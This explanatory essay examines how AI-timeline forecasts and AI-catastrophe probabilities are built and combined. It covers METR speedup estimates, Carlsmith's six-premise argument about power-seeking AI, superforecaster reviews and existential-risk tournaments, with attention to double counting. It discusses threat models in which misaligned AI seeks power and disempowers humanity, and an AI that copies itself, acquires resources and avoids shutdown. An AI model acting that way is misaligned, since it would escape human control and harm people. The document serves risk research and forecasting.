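Three months later, new evidence contradicted the model. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent.

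All the authors now expected a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

One method used by Lifland and colleagues kept the model but used only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speedup, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is a proper way to add evidence if the model is sound, but an observation that was so unlikely under the model is also evidence that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster had thought the model 70 percent likely to be sound, and the speedup had a 20 percent chance under rival models, compared with 4 percent under this one. The probability that the model is sound falls to 32 percent, and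 most of the forecast should then come from the fallback. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, which mostly pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. These methods provide only limited support for one another, because several depend on the METR estimate or on other information from Anthropic.

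Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have read too much into METR's findings, which concern AI that helps with AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to expert ability in every field, and the findings contain no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. Only this second objection would weaken the forecast for automated AI research.

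Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long as those on the companies' real work, at 80 percent success. The group's 2025 model had already allowed for such a gap. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 6 months on real work, and raised this to 10 years on METR's tasks, a factor of 20 in working time. Only the remaining factor of about two would be a reason to delay the group's forecasts, and at 4.5 months per doubling it adds at most five months. But Naam also reports that the gap is growing, so a fixed allowance would eventually be too small.

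### Whether the adjustments have helped

None of the group's milestones has a settled date yet, so nobody can score the adjustments directly. The authors' own forecasts have swung a long way. These are their medians for AGI, in the sense of top-expert-dominating AI:

| Forecast made | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |
| July and August 2025 | 2033 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 |
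| January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | About mid-2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the turn in April mainly to faster progress in AI coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5 months. The fast growth since 2024 had continued, although in December Kokotajlo had thought it would probably fall back toward the long-run average because companies could not keep expanding a new kind of training at the same rate.

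In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that his early forecasts often fell halfway between the long-run trend and the faster recent one, but AI stayed on the faster one. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters were further off than AI experts. These outcomes show that moderating between the two trends made many forecasts of AI progress worse over this period. They cover only about eighteen months and one unusually fast trend, so they don't show that moderation is a bad policy in general.

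Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Even at 75 percent, coding would be automated in mid-2027, well before both the April 2025 model's median of December 2028 and Lifland's 2030. The November forecast also suggests an earlier date, since a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would normally imply a superhuman coder by then.

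On this evidence, Lifland's adjustments for coding made his forecasts less accurate. The new model's date of late 2030 already looks too late, and mid-2032 looks further off. He still had good reasons for the first adjustment, because the 2025 model contained serious mistakes and most of those he corrected had made its date too early. But the group had also underestimated how fast AI would improve, and this larger error had the opposite effect. The milestones could still arrive late, which would make 2030 look more accurate.

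Unknown errors in a model can make its date too early or too late. Forecasters often assume the date is too early because plans, like the textbook team's, tend to leave out obstacles, but models can also leave out sources of speed. Kokotajlo's main adjustment in December 2025 was to keep the model's median and widen the range on both sides, giving 9 percent to AGI by the end of 2026 and 6 percent to no AGI by 2050. That seems better than moving the median when nobody can name the errors. In August 2026 he narrowed the range slightly because the three methods agreed, and three months later METR's estimate fell far out in the model's fast tail.

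## Probabilities of AI catastrophe from experts and superforecasters

Forecasts of AI progress can already be checked against events, but estimates of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 or 2100 cannot, so combining these estimates requires looking at how people arrived at them. One of the most closely reviewed estimates comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

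### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an *existential catastrophe*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from having power. A *misaligned* system, in his argument, seeks power in unintended ways because its objectives are flawed.

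He split the argument into six premises and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
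| High-impact failures: misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the premises. His central estimate ranged from 1 to 10 percent depending on his mood, and plausible low and high values for the premises gave about 1 and 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent, so a comparison with "Carlsmith's 5 percent" uses an outdated figure.

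History influenced Carlsmith's probabilities for several premises, although he didn't use a historical frequency for any premise. He based his 65 percent for timelines partly on recent research at Open Philanthropy, and his references include Cotra's and Davidson's reports. Davidson had already lowered his forecast to account for the decades that passed without AGI. A reader who lowers Carlsmith's total because researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success is therefore probably counting some of those decades twice.

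Carlsmith also had two "outside view" doubts. Visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and the people he talked to about AI were mostly friends and colleagues selected for worrying about it. He wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" both doubts into his probabilities, so his bottom-up model already includes an outside-view adjustment. He didn't say how much he had lowered the probabilities, so a reader who shares the doubts can't tell how much further to lower them.

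### How one base rate can affect several premises

Suppose a forecaster is impressed that no technology has ever taken power from the people who made it. This fact bears on alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Using it for all three is not necessarily double counting, because each probability should reflect everything the forecaster knows. For two premises A and B,

P(A and B | record) = P(A | record) × P(B | A, record).

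The record appears in both terms on the right, but applying the same rate again without allowing for A is a mistake. In the payments example, long outages happened in 2 percent of country-years but after 20 percent of break-ins. A forecaster who enters 2 percent at the last step because long outages are rare will calculate 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.2 percent, which is a tenth of the base rate.

Similarly, anyone estimating the probability of disempowerment has to assume that AI systems have already sought power and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. Most past technologies never did anything like this, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about what would happen next.

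Even small repeated discounts have a large effect. If the forecaster starts from Carlsmith's values and halves the odds of those three premises, the total falls from 5.1 to 1.5 percent. If the forecaster then halves the odds of the total as well, because 1.5 percent still seems high for something unprecedented, it falls to 0.75 percent. If the historical record justified halving the odds of the total only once, the answer should be 2.6 percent.

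Carlsmith used the same consideration to estimate two premises. For alignment difficulty, he expected regulation, liability and public backlash to make developers wary of deploying doubtful systems. For high-impact failures, he expected regulation and market pressure to help prevent mistakes on that scale. If misaligned systems still look attractive to deploy, these pressures have already partly failed and should count for less at the next step. Carlsmith did write that high-impact failures become much more likely once the earlier premises are true, so he allowed for at least some of this, but we can't tell from his 65 percent estimate for high-impact failures whether he allowed for enough.

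### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's work. In September 2022, 21 of them, including ten with expertise in AI, estimated the premises on their own. They then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and updated their forecasts for the last time in May 2023. These were the medians:

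| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total they stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

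Multiplying medians doesn't work like multiplying one person's probabilities, because each median can come from a different forecaster. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell while the median overall probability rose. The superforecasters' overall probability is therefore 1 percent, not 0.2 percent.

The superforecasters' final medians for Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice his figure. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. If the rarity of catastrophes lowered their forecasts, it did so mainly for these last three. It can't explain their disagreement with him on the final premise, because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of values. Carlsmith gave this as one reason not to defer to them on it.

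Most of the forecasters who worked alone gave totals close to the product of their probabilities for the premises, but two gave far higher ones. One put the last three premises at 7, 5 and 6 percent and gave a total of 5 percent, although the product for all the premises was 0.007 percent. The other put them at 40, 15 and 10 percent and gave a total of 15 percent, although the product was 0.4 percent. Both probably estimated the later premises without assuming that the earlier ones were true. An overall 5 percent chance of disempowerment already allows for the possibility that nobody builds such systems, so multiplying it by the timelines premise would count that possibility twice. The two forecasters avoided this error in their totals, but their answers may have lowered the first-round medians for the later premises.

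This is the strongest evidence of double counting in these numbers, but it doesn't establish whether anyone lowered their probabilities for several premises because of the same historical fact. That would require comparing the reasons each forecaster gave.

A recurring reason for optimism among the specialists who had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's argument was the prospect of *warning shots*, rather than a base rate. These are smaller accidents that would prompt people to act in time. One reviewer, Kokotajlo, thought that much of the optimism depended on warning shots or was correlated with them. Carlsmith relied on them for high-impact failures, and a trillion-dollar disaster would itself be a warning before disempowerment. Another reviewer, Neel Nanda, suggested making warning shots a separate premise. That would make it easier to see how often a forecaster relied on them, but repeated reliance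 doesn't prove that anyone gave them too much weight.

### A second set of answers

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI directly. They gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of AGI. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 percent, compared with 1 percent for Carlsmith's argument.

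The superforecasters' answers may be consistent despite the gap, because the two questions differ. The question with the longer horizon allows another 130 years for a catastrophe and includes losses of control that would not satisfy all six premises. But it excludes catastrophes from systems that fall short of AGI, and the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's kind of system an 80 percent chance of existing by 2070, compared with 40 percent for AGI. The answers would agree if a little over 40 percent of the 2.4 percent risk fell before 2070 and the definitions otherwise matched. Testing the forecasters' consistency would require asking each person both questions with the same dates and definitions.

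Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far toward the superforecasters'. He hadn't yet found their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to trust their record on long-range questions. His estimate also took into account that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did, so averaging it with theirs would partly double-count that disagreement.

But he accepted that he should move down somewhat if higher numbers would have moved him up. The move should be small if he had expected the disagreement. Suppose, for example, that his estimate was 10 percent, he had seen an 80 percent chance that the superforecasters would come out lower, and any other result would have raised his estimate to 14 percent. The lower result should then reduce it to 9 percent, since 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.

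### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

Several reviewers had the opposite worry, that splitting an argument into steps makes estimates too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*. Critics of the method point to three causes. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when judging later ones, they hesitate to give very high probabilities, and the conclusion can come true even if a premise is false. If six premises each deserve 98 percent, their combined probability is about 89 percent, but someone who never goes above 90 percent for a premise can't get a combined probability above about 53 percent.

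Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk above 77 percent. He argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Lifland, who estimated 30 percent, thought Carlsmith's framing led people to picture one AI system, when safety requires that nobody deploys a dangerous one. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity. A forecaster who pictures only one developer would put the risk at 10 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten deploys such a system is 65 percent.

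Carlsmith replied to Lifland that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, including misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important, and that he could have emphasised it more. Lifland answered that people still need to know which states would be stable enough to prevent even obvious catastrophes. Lifland seems right on this narrower point, since identifying those states doesn't require judging whether the future would be good in every other way.

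Carlsmith also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many conditions it requires, and that some outcomes do depend on many. He tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He considered this a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the six-premise version. The superforecasters' totals are also inconclusive. Most are close to the products of their premise probabilities, but the forecasters may simply have multiplied those probabilities to get them.

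This dispute matters for double counting because multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps already accounts for how many things have to happen, which people often give as a reason to dismiss long arguments. Carlsmith's six premises average about 61 percent each, and multiplying them gives 5 percent. Lowering that figure because the argument has six steps would count the steps twice. A reader could still lower it on evidence that forecasters overestimate the individual steps of such arguments.

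### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on the risks in question. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for more debate and another round of forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the rules were meant to reward both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

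The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. The two sets of medians are easy to mix up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director quotes 6 and 1 percent from memory as the figures for AI.

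The superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate already reflects their doubts about when advanced AI will arrive. It more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI or transformative AI by 2070. Lowering the 0.38 percent because AGI may be a long way off would therefore count those doubts twice.

The linear average of the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts is 1.7 percent, and geometric pooling gives 1.1 percent. Neither figure combines an outside view from the superforecasters with a separate model from the experts, because the superforecasters considered how AI might cause harm and experts can use base rates too. Members of both groups also read one another's arguments and forecasts in the merged stage, so their final answers are not independent.

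That overlap may have been small. The institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. One participant recalled that their group hardly argued, and a reader noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Forecasters who barely respond to each other's arguments add little new overlap, though they may have read the same material beforehand.

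Selection is another problem. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This could justify discounting the experts' estimates, but worry and knowledge are hard to separate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. They may have missed good arguments, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read those arguments.

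The format of the question can matter more than any of these adjustments. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts had usually thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

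### Two groups with different precedents

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

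The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. Their disagreement therefore did not come from doubt that advanced AI would arrive. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were close, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

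The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both are reference classes, but the first lowers the estimated risk and the second raises it. Averaging the two groups' forecasts therefore mixes two outside views, along with two sets of beliefs about how AI works.

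Readers of the results suggested further precedents supporting the sceptics. One listed six things that have never happened, including AGI, superintelligent AI, a technology deadly enough to kill everyone, and supply chains automated enough to run without people. Most of these may not have happened because nobody has yet built sufficiently capable machines. A forecaster who lowers the risk separately for each item could therefore count that one fact several times. Once a scenario assumes such machines exist, much of the list becomes weaker evidence against catastrophe.

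Another reader said that if an argument fails to persuade forecasters with good records, it is probably too weak to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. It is evidence that the sceptics were not persuaded, but they also distrusted long arguments. Lowering a forecast once because they disagree and again because long arguments are unreliable would count much the same reason twice.

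The project also tried to find events that could happen by 2030 and would bring the sides' risk estimates closer together. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. The new figure would still reflect their belief that the world changes slowly, so lowering it toward 0.1 percent because an AI takeover is unprecedented would be double counting.

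### The first results

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended current trends.

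Those rules did well partly because many of the questions, unlike those on AI progress, concerned rare events or slow trends. For four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

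These errors are consistent with forecasters relying too heavily on slow change in the past, but they don't show that anyone counted it twice. They are also more relevant to timelines than to disempowerment, where the superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on existential risk, so the results give little reason to favour either group's estimate of catastrophe. The errors are still a reason to revise any part of a risk estimate that depended on AI improving slowly.

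### Estimates from 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The conditional figures below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the rest come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of forecasts by language models.

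| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. As with the conditional forecasts of epidemics, someone who agrees with the experts and becomes convinced that the rapid scenario will happen should use 10 percent for 2100, without averaging it with the unconditional 5 percent.

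In their written reasons, some experts also said they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A reader who lowers the experts' estimates because governments react to disasters may therefore be counting this reason twice, though the medians don't show how much it affected them.

Categories of risk can overlap as well. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Here "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent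 and 10 percent if they all described the same event. One cyberattack could belong under misuse, system failure and dangerous capabilities, so anyone who combines the categories has to avoid counting it three times.

The language models' higher figures are not fully independent evidence either. The institute uses the median answer of four models, which come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their errors were as correlated as the 0.77 found for earlier models on ordinary forecasting questions, the four would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Their answers may also draw on the experts' published forecasts. Their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, so forecasters with much the same information can still differ by a factor of five.
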